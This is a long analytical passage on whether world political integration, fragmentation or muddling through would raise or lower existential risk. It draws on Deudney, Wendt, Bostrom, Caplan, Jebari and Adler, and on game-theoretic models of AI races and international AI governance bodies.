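Deudney's route, set out in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (2024), starts from the vulnerability of states to nuclear weapons. Deudney takes up the old comparison of states to billiard balls, which can survive collisions, and says nuclear weapons turned them into eggs. In the late 1940s, many thinkers concluded that only a world state could keep the eggs from breaking, but they could find no checks and balances strong enough to stop it from becoming a tyranny. Deudney proposes something more like an egg carton, which would keep states apart without merging them.

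States would reach integration through successively deeper arms control. They would first inventory all the uranium and plutonium that bombs require and stop producing more plutonium. This is more practical than it sounds, because the world's stock would roughly fill a school basketball gymnasium and gives off radiation that inspectors can detect. States would then dismantle their deployed weapons but keep the means to rebuild some of them at heavily protected sites that other members could monitor. A state that cheated would gain little, because its rivals could rearm too.

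Integration is meant to put more time between a decision to use nuclear weapons and the ability to use them. States would require several authorities to consent during that time, and would write matching limits into their own constitutions. Leaders who broke the rules would face personal criminal liability. Deudney also wants military laboratories opened to outsiders, so that nobody can prepare the next weapon in secret. Members could withdraw from the union, which is one of its protections against tyranny.

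Integration has a partial precedent in the diplomacy between Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan that ended the Cold War and cut nuclear arsenals substantially. Deudney credits ideas like these with guiding that diplomacy. But since about 2000, much of that progress has been reversed. The United States has left several major treaties, and its relations with Russia are the worst they have been since the most dangerous years of the Cold War. Deudney blames states for failing to maintain arms control, not arms control itself. That may be fair, but states would need a reason to keep maintaining an order meant to last for centuries.

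The plan also requires the most from the governments least likely to agree to it. A nuclear-armed autocracy could see a requirement for open laboratories and courts with power over its leaders as an attempt to overthrow it. The inspection scheme also depends on nuclear weapons needing a scarce material that is hard to hide. Engineered pathogens can multiply from a small sample, and people can copy AI software, so success with nuclear weapons would not show that the same method works for these dangers.

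### The struggle for recognition

Wendt agrees with Deudney that modern weapons have made separate states unsafe but doubts that danger alone would unite them. Nuclear powers can deter each other and may prefer a stand-off to giving up sovereignty. Even if everyone would be safer under a common authority, no state wants to disarm first.

What closes the gap, in Wendt's theory, is a desire for recognition, meaning that people and groups want others to treat them as having rights and a standing of their own. They will sometimes risk their lives for it. One-sided recognition doesn't last, because those who go without it resist, and because respect that a master forces out of a slave is worth little to the master. When two groups do recognise each other, they begin to form a common identity. Wendt combines this desire with the arms race, which makes war steadily more destructive, and derives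 five stages:

1. In a system of states, nobody recognises anybody. Either one state conquers the others, or they exhaust themselves and accept each other's right to exist.
2. In a society of states, governments respect each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars. As these become costlier, citizens grow less willing to die in them.
3. In a world society, states settle disputes peacefully, but nobody has to help the victim of an aggressor.
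4. Under collective security, all defend each. Any member can still leave and rearm, so everyone's safety depends on the goodwill of others.
5. In a world state, recognition becomes a right that a common authority enforces.

The world can skip stages or slide back, but Wendt thinks every stage before the last is unstable. He argues that great powers will resist longest, since they have the most to lose, but will give way when weapons spread to small states and armed groups that can then threaten them. In 2003 he guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 to 200 years, with a question mark after the 200. His argument does not depend on this estimate.

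Wendt's theory is very hard to refute because it allows any number of setbacks and sets no deadline. In an exchange published as Shannon and Wendt (2005), *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Vaughn Shannon objected that a world state is not inevitable once human agency is properly taken into account. People working on existential risk have a further reason for caution, because Wendt's process depends partly on weapons becoming more destructive. The pressure that pushes states together therefore also makes extinction more likely on the way, and a setback that killed everyone would end the process before its stages were complete.

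### Integration after a severe shock

World wars led to the creation of both the League of Nations and the United Nations. Bostrom infers that a war fought with weapons of mass destruction could speed up the creation of a singleton by showing the harm that failing to coordinate causes. Wendt suggests that the shared memory of a disaster such as a regional nuclear war could stop states from returning to rivalry.

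Deudney used to expect something similar but has since become doubtful. The interview *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (Deudney, 2016) includes his warning that the use of nuclear weapons might instead begin a long period of further arms racing and use. History supports both possibilities. The First World War produced the League of Nations, but its members were fighting again within twenty-one years of the armistice. Jebari and Adler note that during the COVID-19 pandemic, governments hoarded protective equipment, withheld data and spread disinformation about each other's vaccines.

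A shock can produce integration only if it frightens the great powers without destroying their ability to act. They also have to blame the lack of common institutions more than they blame each other, which is easier after an accident or a natural pandemic than after an attack. And somebody needs to have a workable plan ready, because the willingness to reform may not last long. A foundation could reasonably pay for such plans in advance, though it could not reasonably count on a catastrophe to put them into effect.

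### Conquest and advanced AI

Most states grew by force, and some early nuclear thinkers wanted to unite the world the same way. The American writer James Burnham proposed that the United States use its brief nuclear monopoly to destroy the Soviet Union and then set up a world government.

Deudney argues that a state can no longer unite the world by conquest. A conqueror needs to be far stronger than its victims, but nuclear weapons make it easier for states to destroy each other and let even a much weaker state destroy its attacker.

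Bostrom sees a way around this. A group with a decisive lead in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom) could use it to stop others from catching up. The economist Bryan Caplan replies that modern communications would spread the breakthrough before its owner had time to reorder world politics. Whether this would work therefore depends on how long the lead lasted and whether its owner could disable other countries' nuclear forces in that time. A rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack first, so the attempt is dangerous even if it fails. Bostrom also warns of the harm and risks of trying to create a singleton by force while opponents still hold significant power.

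### What integration would do to the risk of extinction

Jebari and Adler make the most direct case that integration would make humanity safer. They use it to defend the "time of perils" hypothesis, according to which extinction risk is unusually high now but will fall permanently to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. This hypothesis matters because preventing extinction today secures a vast future only if later dangers do not soon end it.

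They attribute the fall to a world system of governance, which could be a world state or a union of states. Such a system makes war between great powers less likely, and they argue that only such a war would use enough nuclear or biological weapons to threaten the species. It also ends the security competition that makes states careless even in peacetime. The Soviet Union, for example, built the capacity to produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and in 1979 one of its facilities accidentally released anthrax spores.

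The third way is better cooperation. A world system could tax or sanction states that leave the work to others. It could build enough trust for projects that would otherwise look threatening, such as a system for deflecting asteroids. Carl Sagan thought such a system would add to the danger in a world without trusted global institutions. A world system could also free some of the money that governments spend on their militaries, which came to $2.4 trillion in 2023.

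Jebari and Adler apply these mechanisms to six groups of hazards:

| Hazard | How rivalry or poor coordination adds to it | What a world system would change |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear winter | Great-power war; arms races | Less war and less competition |
| Severe global warming | Free-riding, mistrust, lack of money | Enforced contributions, more trust, savings on defence |
| AI | An arms race; regulation too weak because states distrust each other | Less competition and workable global rules |
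| Biological weapons | Use in war; arms races; weak regulation | Less war, less competition and workable global rules |
| Asteroids and supervolcanoes | Ineffective joint responses; defences that rivals fear | Joint action and more trust |
| Pandemics | Conflicts that spread disease; disinformation; vaccine hoarding | Less conflict, more trust and joint action |

The mechanisms are plausible, but part of the conclusion follows from the definition. Jebari and Adler define a world system of governance as a set of institutions that would significantly reduce the risk of war between states, settle conflicts with legitimate authority and greatly ease cooperation, so institutions that failed to do this would not count. The table cannot show whether the institutions that states actually build will meet this definition, which remains an open question.

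The benefit also varies by hazard. It is largest where rivalry causes most of the risk, as with nuclear war, and smaller for a pathogen that a small group makes in secret or an AI system that its developers wrongly believe to be safe. A world government could not prevent a volcanic eruption, although it might distribute food better afterwards. So the foundation would still have reason to pay for food reserves and technical safety research in a well-integrated world.

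The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that unification would help much even with the large risks. On this view, a national government protects humanity only in proportion to the share of humanity it governs. The United States has 4.2 per cent of the world's people, so a world state would have roughly 20 times its incentive to prevent extinction. China has 17 per cent, so a world state would have about six times its incentive. Thorstad does not think a factor of 20 should reassure anyone who believes the risk is high.

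Jebari and Adler reply that unification would help mainly by changing the situation governments face, not by making them care more about survival. Two rivals may both fear a dangerous technology and still race to build it, because each fears the other getting it first. Making both care 20 times as much about survival might not end the race, but an authority that could hold both to a limit would.

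This is a good answer for hazards that come from rivalry. It is weaker for asteroids or laboratory accidents, where nobody is racing and the problem is that governments spend too little. Even there, a factor of 20 can change a decision. Suppose a warning system costs 1 billion dollars and is worth 10 billion to the world. The American share is only 420 million, so a government that counted only that share would not build it alone, but a world government would. Thorstad's calculation also assumes that governments act for their citizens. A world government that acted mainly to stay in power might take less care of humanity than some national governments do now.

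### Whether a world system would arrive in time

Jebari and Adler point to two trends to argue that a world system would come within centuries rather than millennia. World trade (imports plus exports) rose from about 25 per cent of global economic output in 1972 to about 63 per cent in 2022. International institutions also multiplied, with the Helsinki Accords in 1975, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1994 and the International Criminal Court in 2002.

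Fifty years of data cannot support a projection over several hundred years. Trade would reach 139 per cent of output in 2122 if it kept adding the same number of percentage points each year, and 400 per cent if it kept growing at the same rate. Both projections fit the two observed figures equally well. Nobody knows what level of trade, if any, makes war impossible, and Europe's great powers went to war in 1914 even though they were major trading partners.

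The list of institutions has a similar weakness. The newest, the International Criminal Court, dates from 2002, and the United States, China and Russia have stayed out of it. Extinction risk depends on whether the strongest states accept limits on their most dangerous weapons, and according to Deudney those limits have been weakening since the turn of the century. The trends up to 2022 show that deep integration is possible among willing states, but not that the great powers are moving towards it.

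Jebari and Adler also draw support from the range of theories that predict a world system. They take one theory each from realism, which focuses on security and survival; constructivism, which focuses on ideas and identity; and liberalism. They stay neutral about which theory is right and claim only that one of the outcomes is likely.

Theories that contradict each other can still raise the probability of an outcome they all predict. If an analyst gave each of three incompatible theories a 15 per cent chance of being right, and each predicted some kind of world system, the chance of getting one would be at least 45 per cent. But the theories would not corroborate one another, so the total is only as reliable as the three estimates. The remaining 55 per cent would belong to theories that may predict no such system.

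The three are also not independent. Wendt takes the argument about weapons directly from Deudney, so an error in that argument would damage both. Deudney is also an unusual realist to choose, because he has written that the newer case for abolishing nuclear weapons makes little sense to most forms of realism. According to Wendt, realists usually expect endless conflict and liberals usually expect peace among states that remain sovereign, and neither view leads to a world state.

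John Mearsheimer, a prominent realist, rejects both the peaceful and the violent routes to integration. He argues that states without a protector above them must compete for power, and that the institutions they create serve the interests of the strongest. He also argues that no state could conquer the world, because the "stopping power of water" makes it hard for armies to cross oceans and subdue a distant great power. Jebari and Adler respond to this second point that nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-range drones and cyberattacks already let states project power much further than the British Empire could, and that oceans will matter even less in future.

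Jebari and Adler are probably right about the oceans, but their reply is weak because nuclear retaliation is now a greater barrier to conquest than water, and better ships do not remove it. Mearsheimer's first point, about institutions, applies to the peaceful routes that they mostly rely on, and they leave it to liberal scholars to dispute.

### Whether it would last

A world system that collapsed after three centuries would not end the time of perils. Jebari and Adler reply that the theorists expect their systems to be stable: Wendt because only a world state can guarantee recognition, Fukuyama because democracies have no reason to fight each other, and Deudney because all sides would jointly control the means of destruction.

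These reasons conflict. Deudney gives members a right to withdraw because a union that nobody can leave might become a tyranny. Wendt thinks that right makes collective security unstable, since a state could withdraw, rearm and attack. If Wendt is right, Deudney's union is only a temporary stage, while Deudney's argument implies that Wendt's world state may last but might become tyrannical. Evidence for one account of stability counts against the other, so an analyst cannot use both to support the claim that integration will be permanent.

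Deudney's claim of stability also holds only while Earth is the only geopolitical actor. Independent settlements in space would bring back the problem of rival powers with no authority above them. Long-run scenarios that combine a united Earth with expansion to other planets therefore need an account of who governs the settlers.

### Lasting tyranny and shared error

Jebari and Adler confine their argument to extinction. A permanent tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe, and integration could make one more likely.

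Caplan sets out the case in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Twentieth-century totalitarian governments were very secure under committed leaders, even during famines, but they were vulnerable when new leaders took over. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping dismantled much of Mao's system, and Gorbachev's reforms ended in the collapse of the Soviet Union. Caplan thinks new leaders moderated mainly because they could see richer and happier countries abroad. A regime could isolate itself to keep future leaders from making such comparisons, but it would then fall behind its rivals.

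A world government could stagnate for centuries without anyone overtaking it, and its officials would have no better society to compare it with. New technology could also deal with the succession problem. Caplan mentions brain scans that expose secret doubters, drugs or genetic selection that make people docile, and life extension that keeps the first dictator in office.

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate rises to 25 per cent if the number of countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1 per cent if the number does not decrease. These are one economist's guesses, but together they imply a limit on how likely he thinks a single world country is. If every future without one carried only the 0.1 per cent risk, the chance of a single country would have to be about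 20 per cent to give 5 per cent overall. Caplan thinks a world of a few totalitarian states would be dangerous too, so the implied chance is lower than that.

Caplan warns that exaggerated fear of other disasters could lead people to accept a world government. In a post for Econlib (2008), he repeated that unification might be the greater threat, but added that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of a perpetual regime much lower than 5 per cent. This estimate and Caplan's are for different things, since a tyranny could last a thousand years and still end.

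Bostrom also suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan answered that any world government would start out democratic, and that the danger lies in what it becomes later, when no free country remains outside it. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people whom a national government treats badly can sometimes move abroad, but nobody could move away from a world government.

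Wendt replies that a despotic world state would not last, because people without recognition would keep fighting for it. Some history supports this, as the European empires broke up when their subjects demanded self-determination. But Wendt accepts that unequal orders have survived for long periods, and the technologies on Caplan's list could weaken the desire for recognition or stop anyone from acting on it. Wendt also observes that sovereign states already kill foreigners without answering to them. That is a serious fault in the present system, though the victims' own governments can sometimes resist such killing.

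A world government could also do permanent harm without being cruel. Bostrom's objection that "all the eggs are in one basket" applies equally to honest mistakes. Suppose a world regulator approved a flawed safety test for advanced AI, and every developer relied on it. With several regulators, one might have chosen a different test and found the flaw. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies and regional practices. This would take some effort, because the liberal route to integration works largely by making rules the same everywhere.

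The risk estimate therefore depends partly on which institution is built. An inspectorate that checks laboratories for a few dangerous technologies, answers to several governments and has no forces of its own would do little to help a future tyrant. A world executive with an army and general powers would help much more. The inspectorate is safer against tyranny, but a great power can defy or leave it when its limits matter most.

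## Fragmentation: what it requires and how it would change the risk

People use "fragmentation" for three different conditions. Some mean rival blocs, in which states gather around competing great powers. Some mean disconnected states, where most governments look after themselves and make deals case by case. Others mean many overlapping institutions with no one in charge. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the word for a patchwork of organisations that deal with the same issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules.

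Fragmentation scenarios include only worlds of rival blocs or disconnected states. Overlapping institutions can exist under any world order, and they multiply even in "flowing", the GLOBE project's most cooperative world. Confusing them with fragmentation leads to bad arguments. For example, if governments can manage AI with several treaties instead of one, that is weak evidence that hostile blocs would avoid a war.

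### Four fragmented worlds

Saz-Carranza and colleagues describe two fragmented worlds in 2035, which they call "drifting" and "shifting". The Blavatnik School of Government describes two more in 2040, "G vs G" and "G Zero".

| World | Relations between powers | Trade and money | Shared institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | Two hostile blocs; no top-level meetings between the US and China since 2025 | A trade body for each bloc; separate dollar and renminbi systems | Security Council eroded; G20 no longer meets; nuclear inspectors remain |
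| G vs G | Open antagonism between the US and China | Two payment systems; frequent economic coercion | IMF paralysed in a crisis; deals depend on individual leaders |
| Shifting | Alliances change with short-term interests | A patchwork of two-country trade deals; existing financial bodies survive | Security Council deadlocked; small, poorly funded groups |
| G Zero | The US withdraws; China acts where it has interests | Several reserve currencies; China's payment system carries half of transactions | G7 defunct; World Trade Organization (WTO) has a Chinese head |

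In "Drifting" and "G vs G", the world is split into rival blocs. For the split to last, each side has to be able to do without the other's goods, money and technology, which is difficult. In 2025 China responded to American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, and the two governments were still discussing supplies in September 2026. Separate technical standards would make a split last longer. Once a country's phone networks, payments and AI tools follow one bloc's standards, switching is expensive, and its firms have an interest in staying.

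Blocs can exist with or without channels for crisis talks. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, during the Cold War. Governments can also restore such channels faster than they can rebuild trade. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed at their September 2026 summit to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, although they made no breakthrough on their basic differences. An analyst should therefore treat the loss of crisis channels as a separate factor, since it could make the same two blocs much more dangerous.

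Nuclear deterrence could keep the world divided into rival blocs for decades by making conquest too risky. The division could end through a thaw, the collapse of one side (as with the Soviet Union in 1991), or war.

A world of disconnected states requires that no great power be both willing to lead and able to hold followers. In "G Zero", successive American presidents leave institutions or stop funding them, and the European Union spends 5 per cent of its output on defence. The United Arab Emirates hedges between the powers by setting up an investment fund named after Donald Trump's "MAGA" slogan and planning a green technology park co-funded with China. In "shifting", governments avoid anything with short-term downsides, which would rule out most preparation for rare disasters. These worlds last as long as states gain more from hedging than from choosing a side. A serious military threat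 could push states into blocs, and a rising power could slowly take on the leading role, as China partly does in "G Zero".

The Blavatnik team imagined the same crisis in both of its fragmented worlds. Unrest disrupts shipping through the Panama Canal, and American troops take over the canal. In "G Zero", China protests at the Security Council, then informally agrees to stay out of Panama in return for fewer American naval deployments in the South China Sea. In "G vs G", the United States coerces its allies into sanctioning Chinese companies, China restricts exports of all critical minerals and expands its naval operations, and stock markets fall on fears of war. The scenarios describe a plausible way for hostility to make the same event more dangerous, even though institutions are weak in both worlds, but these imagined outcomes prove nothing about real governments.

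### Great-power war

Fragmentation could make war more likely because each side would have less to lose from it and would be worse at understanding the other. The loss of trade could raise or lower that risk. In "G vs G", China's mineral restrictions hurt because the economies still depend on each other. Blocs that had separated completely could not threaten each other's supplies, but they would also have less reason to keep the peace.

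Misreading a rival's capabilities is a more serious problem. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a disagreement about how AI would affect it. James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a single strike. The defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and keep other means of delivery, while the attacker could never test the plan under real conditions. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain this ability may attack first.

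Sarah Kreps thinks the danger lies in a long period when nobody knows how far the others have got. From 1945 to 1962, similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps concludes that a faster race could be safer if both sides could observe its progress. This is hard in a fragmented world, where governments have fewer contacts and more reason to hide their work. Information can also make a race worse, because two states that learn they are level may drop precautions to get ahead, though they may relax if they learn they are far apart.

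### Races with less care for safety

A state that slows down to make a technology safe bears all the disadvantages of the delay, while a disaster would harm everyone. This gives rivals a reason to take risks that they would all prefer to avoid. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which states can deploy a technology before they know how to control its dangers. In the model, the state that is behind holds back from using the risky technology unless it catches up, as long as the rivals are only moderately hostile or it is much less capable than its rival. Two bitter rivals of similar strength are therefore a greater worry than a dozen states that mostly ignore each other.

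Theorists disagree about which game best describes the AI race. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation would bring the United States and China the most growth but each does better by sabotaging the other. The possibility of "wonder weapons" or a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. But cooperation becomes possible when the model includes existential risks that accumulate as the race goes on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) traces a similar change of view among researchers, some of whom now describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would pause if it expected the other to.

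Suppose each of two governments values a joint pause at 4, a race by both at 2, and pausing while its rival races at 0. If racing alone is worth 5, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the governments face a prisoner's dilemma. If racing alone is worth only 3, because the winner might lose control of the technology, the best choice depends on the probability *p* that the rival will pause. Pausing is then worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so pausing is better if *p* is above two-thirds.

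In the trust dilemma, fragmentation does harm by lowering *p*. Two governments that would both prefer to pause may race because they have no inspectors and no regular talks. The foundation's money for treaty institutions could do a lot of good in this case. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspectors would report cheating, but their reports would change nothing unless somebody could punish it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds a reason to act early. It models two firms whose capabilities can exceed a rising safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutions. In one pattern of behaviour, a firm that is behind always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance beyond the threshold and then waits for the threshold or its rival to catch up. Firms that are level race if they are too far past the threshold, and otherwise both pause. The authors think the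 results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, a pause would be easier to agree on before the technology is far ahead of the means of controlling it.

Rivals can also end a race by making a trade. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer because each side gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. But when the prize for winning is large, the pact works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large.

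Races can arise between companies as well as between states. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage gives evidence that AI companies were cutting corners. External testing of new models had shrunk to days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy that allowed weaker safeguards if competitors weakened theirs. These firms operate in countries that are friendly with each other, so a more united world would still have to restrain commercial competition.

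### Failure to share warnings in a pandemic

A government that reports an outbreak early helps other countries but may suffer travel bans and lost trade. In a fragmented world, it can expect less help in return. When the Blavatnik School of Government team tested the "G Zero" scenario with a pandemic, China reserved its exports for neighbours and allies, then used the WTO to push through a supply agreement that served its own needs. The exercise covered exports and loans but not warnings, so it doesn't show how long a government would delay reporting an outbreak.

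If infections double every week, a four-week delay in reporting an outbreak means 16 times as many cases when other countries begin to respond. Hostile governments might also mistake a natural outbreak or a laboratory accident for an attack.

A world of disconnected states would cooperate less against a pandemic, but it would also have less travel, which would slow the spread of a disease and might leave some populations untouched. The loss of cooperation probably matters more in an ordinary pandemic, though if an engineered pathogen threatened the species, isolated populations might save it, provided they closed their borders in time. Food reserves would help them stay isolated.

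### Bans that nobody can enforce

If one state could use a technology to kill everyone, a ban on it is only as effective as its weakest enforcement. The states that stand to gain most from a technology often refuse to limit it. Cihon and colleagues note that technologically superior states have broadly opposed both a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, and a convention on cyberwarfare.

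Blocs add a second difficulty, because governments judge violations by who commits them. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, observes that many governments quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons out of sympathy for its defence against Russia. Whether or not that was justified, a ban on something far more dangerous would fail if every bloc excused its allies' violations.

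AI is also difficult to inspect. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military AI often work in the same way, so inspectors would need access to a country's economic and military secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts. This could help rivals tell weapons from ordinary software, but it would not stop a state willing to stay outside the cartel from building a dangerous system.

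### The case for many centres of power

A divided world has advantages, some of which bear directly on existential risk. Independent governments can catch one another's errors, and they are harder for one tyrant to control than a world government would be. They can also try different policies and copy what works.

Writers on AI often support this case with Elinor Ostrom's work on "polycentric" governance, in which many public and private bodies share a task with no single body in charge. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites Ostrom's studies of water and fisheries and concludes that networks may suit AI better than a single point of control. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) gives two reasons to expect an advantage: overlapping jurisdictions find workable rules sooner by trying several at once, and anyone trying to capture the system must win over more people who could block them.

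Fishers can learn by trial and error because a fishery can survive a bad season. The argument is weaker for a technology whose first serious failure might leave no chance to try again. Even *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which favours many centres for their resilience and variety, calls for treaties and standards bodies to coordinate on existential risks.

Suppose five authorities each have a 10 per cent chance of making a certain grave mistake, independently of one another. If one mistake is enough to cause the catastrophe, as when any one of them could release an engineered pathogen, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If disaster happens only when all five fail, as when any one of them could preserve free government, the chance is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. A single authority equally prone to the mistake would give a 10 per cent chance in both cases, so dividing power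 makes the first danger about four times as likely and almost removes the second.

Real authorities are not independent, because they copy each other's rules, buy from the same suppliers and employ people trained in the same places. Five regulators that all relied on one company's safety test would offer little more protection than one regulator. Surveillance technology could also spread to every bloc, so each could become a tyranny.

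### What history suggests about centralised AI governance

Cihon and colleagues asked whether AI needs one central international body or whether many would be enough. They used six criteria and examined the record of trade, environmental and other agreements.

One reason to prefer a central body is its political power. The WTO's rules carry so much weight that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking them, though this also shows that a strong central body can discourage good policies elsewhere. Another reason is that separate treaties can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took nearly thirty years to agree on a correction.

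Centralisation is also more efficient and makes participation easier. With one organisation, members pay for one secretariat and send delegates to one set of meetings. Poorer countries and civil society groups struggle to follow negotiations in many places at once.

Speed and flexibility are arguments against centralised governance. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree tariff cuts of 26 per cent. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree cuts of 38 per cent. Central bodies may also be brittle, because lobbyists have only one target and a public failure can discredit later attempts. A fragmented system fails completely only if all its parts fail together, although a powerful state or company can afford to send representatives to all of them.

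A central body must also choose between having many members and having strict rules. Negotiators weakened the legal obligations in the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. Smaller agreements can let a reluctant power accept some limits when it would reject a full package.

The last two criteria, forum shopping and policy coordination, don't clearly favour either centralised or fragmented governance. Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever organisation is most likely to give the answer one wants. Rich countries used it to move intellectual property rules out of a UN body where developing countries had more influence and eventually into the WTO. But campaigners against landmines also used it, and got a ban by leaving a stalled forum. A single body can coordinate policy by avoiding contradictory rules, but separate bodies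 sometimes coordinate on their own. Many trade agreements eventually came together in the WTO, after decades of delay.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that design matters more than the number of institutions, and that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They expected fragmentation to persist and advised watching whether the separate bodies organised themselves. This advice is sensible for most uses of AI, but it is incomplete as a guide to existential risk because the historical cases come from fields where governments could fix their mistakes later. Thirty years was long enough to correct a treaty on refrigerants, but it may be far too long for a technology that can cause irreversible harm.

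### What has changed since 2020

The prediction that fragmentation would persist has held up. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no clear hierarchy, and Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) recommended strengthening the existing, weak one. A later study by Johannes Geith and others coded more than a hundred AI governance institutions and found them concentrated in Europe, with little division of labour. According to Chesterman, the UN estimated in 2024 that only seven states had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, while about a hundred had joined none.

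More worryingly, the overlapping institutions may be dividing along political lines. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared 15 AI governance bodies and documents. They scored each one's emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracted its scores for rights and safety. The European Union's AI Act scored −2 and China's proposed WAICO +2. Western-led bodies often admit only states that share certain values, whereas WAICO was to be open to any sovereign state.

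The index exaggerates the contrast a little. A body that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1, so a body can have a positive score without neglecting safety. The study also coded WAICO from its plans, before the organisation existed.

China and 28 other countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Brazil and Indonesia, founded WAICO in July 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the aim as shaping technology governance outside the UN system. Still, the UN Secretary-General attended its founding. According to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, the founding agreement lists safety among its aims. WAICO could become one bloc's AI institution, or one of several overlapping bodies that share members.

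Two later arguments suggest that counting institutions misses the main problem. In a review of a 2025 book by Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 comparison, Chesterman objects that good design is of little use if those with power have no reason to adopt it. Governments control markets and infrastructure, but a few companies decide what advanced AI to build and when to release it. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) separates commercial AI, which overlapping institutions handle fairly well, from AI that states treat as a source of strategic power, for which they rely on measures such as export controls. If this is right, success with commercial standards is little evidence of whether rivals would restrain the systems most likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

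### Evidence that would settle it for a given risk

For each hazard, the analyst should first find out how many failures it takes to cause a catastrophe and how independent the authorities are of one another. An audit could check whether regulators in different countries run their own safety tests or all reuse the same one. If they reuse the same test, having separate regulators gives little protection against shared error.

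The remaining evidence differs by hazard:

- For war, it matters whether leaders answer crisis channels during a real incident and whether the talks change what their forces do. The existence of a channel is weak evidence.
- For AI races, researchers could compare how long developers test their systems when a foreign rival is close behind and when it is far behind. Shorter testing under foreign pressure, but not under equal domestic pressure, would point to fragmentation as the cause.
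- For pandemics, the useful measure is the number of days between a government's first detection of an outbreak and its warning to others, inside its own bloc and outside it. Researchers would have to set any extra delay against the slower spread of disease between countries with less travel.
- For bans, it matters whether rival states accept the same limits in practice, even under separate treaties, and whether they punish violations by their friends.
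- For tyranny, the question is whether people and states can still refuse the demands of a great power and find support elsewhere.

Cihon and colleagues suggest monitoring the institutions themselves by asking whether their rules conflict, whether they help each other, and whether they fill gaps in coverage. Researchers could use expert surveys, maps of the links between organisations and automated comparison of their documents. For existential risk, filling gaps matters most. Ten organisations with compatible principles would still leave the world exposed if none of them covered the most dangerous systems, or if the states building those systems belonged to none of them.

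## Muddling through: what it requires and how long it can last

Governments can muddle through without choosing to, because they only have to leave their institutions roughly as they are and deal with each crisis when it comes. Integration, by contrast, would require the great powers to give up vetoes and admit inspectors, and a world of rival blocs would require each bloc to build its own payment systems and supply chains. This is why people so often treat muddling through as the default.

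International institutions are also durable and hard to change. Enlarging the Security Council would require the consent of two-thirds of the UN's 193 members, including all five permanent members of the Council, and the states that favour enlargement disagree about who should get the new seats. Yet states rarely leave international institutions. Kahler (2026), in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, finds that a decade of nationalist backlash has had no discernible effect on withdrawals from international organisations, and that the WTO keeps gaining members even as it loses influence. The United States is the main exception, having left the World Health Organization (WHO), the Paris Agreement and dozens of other bodies, though its record varies by issue and institution, according to Romero and Patrick (2026) in *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform?*.

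James Joyner of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, called the "Barely keeping afloat" scenario "muddling through" and remarked that the world had followed this course since shortly after the Second World War. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the period includes the Cold War, when two hostile blocs dominated world politics, and many analysts would class those decades as fragmentation. If muddling through includes everything short of world government or world war, it will last a long time by definition.

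### Three conditions

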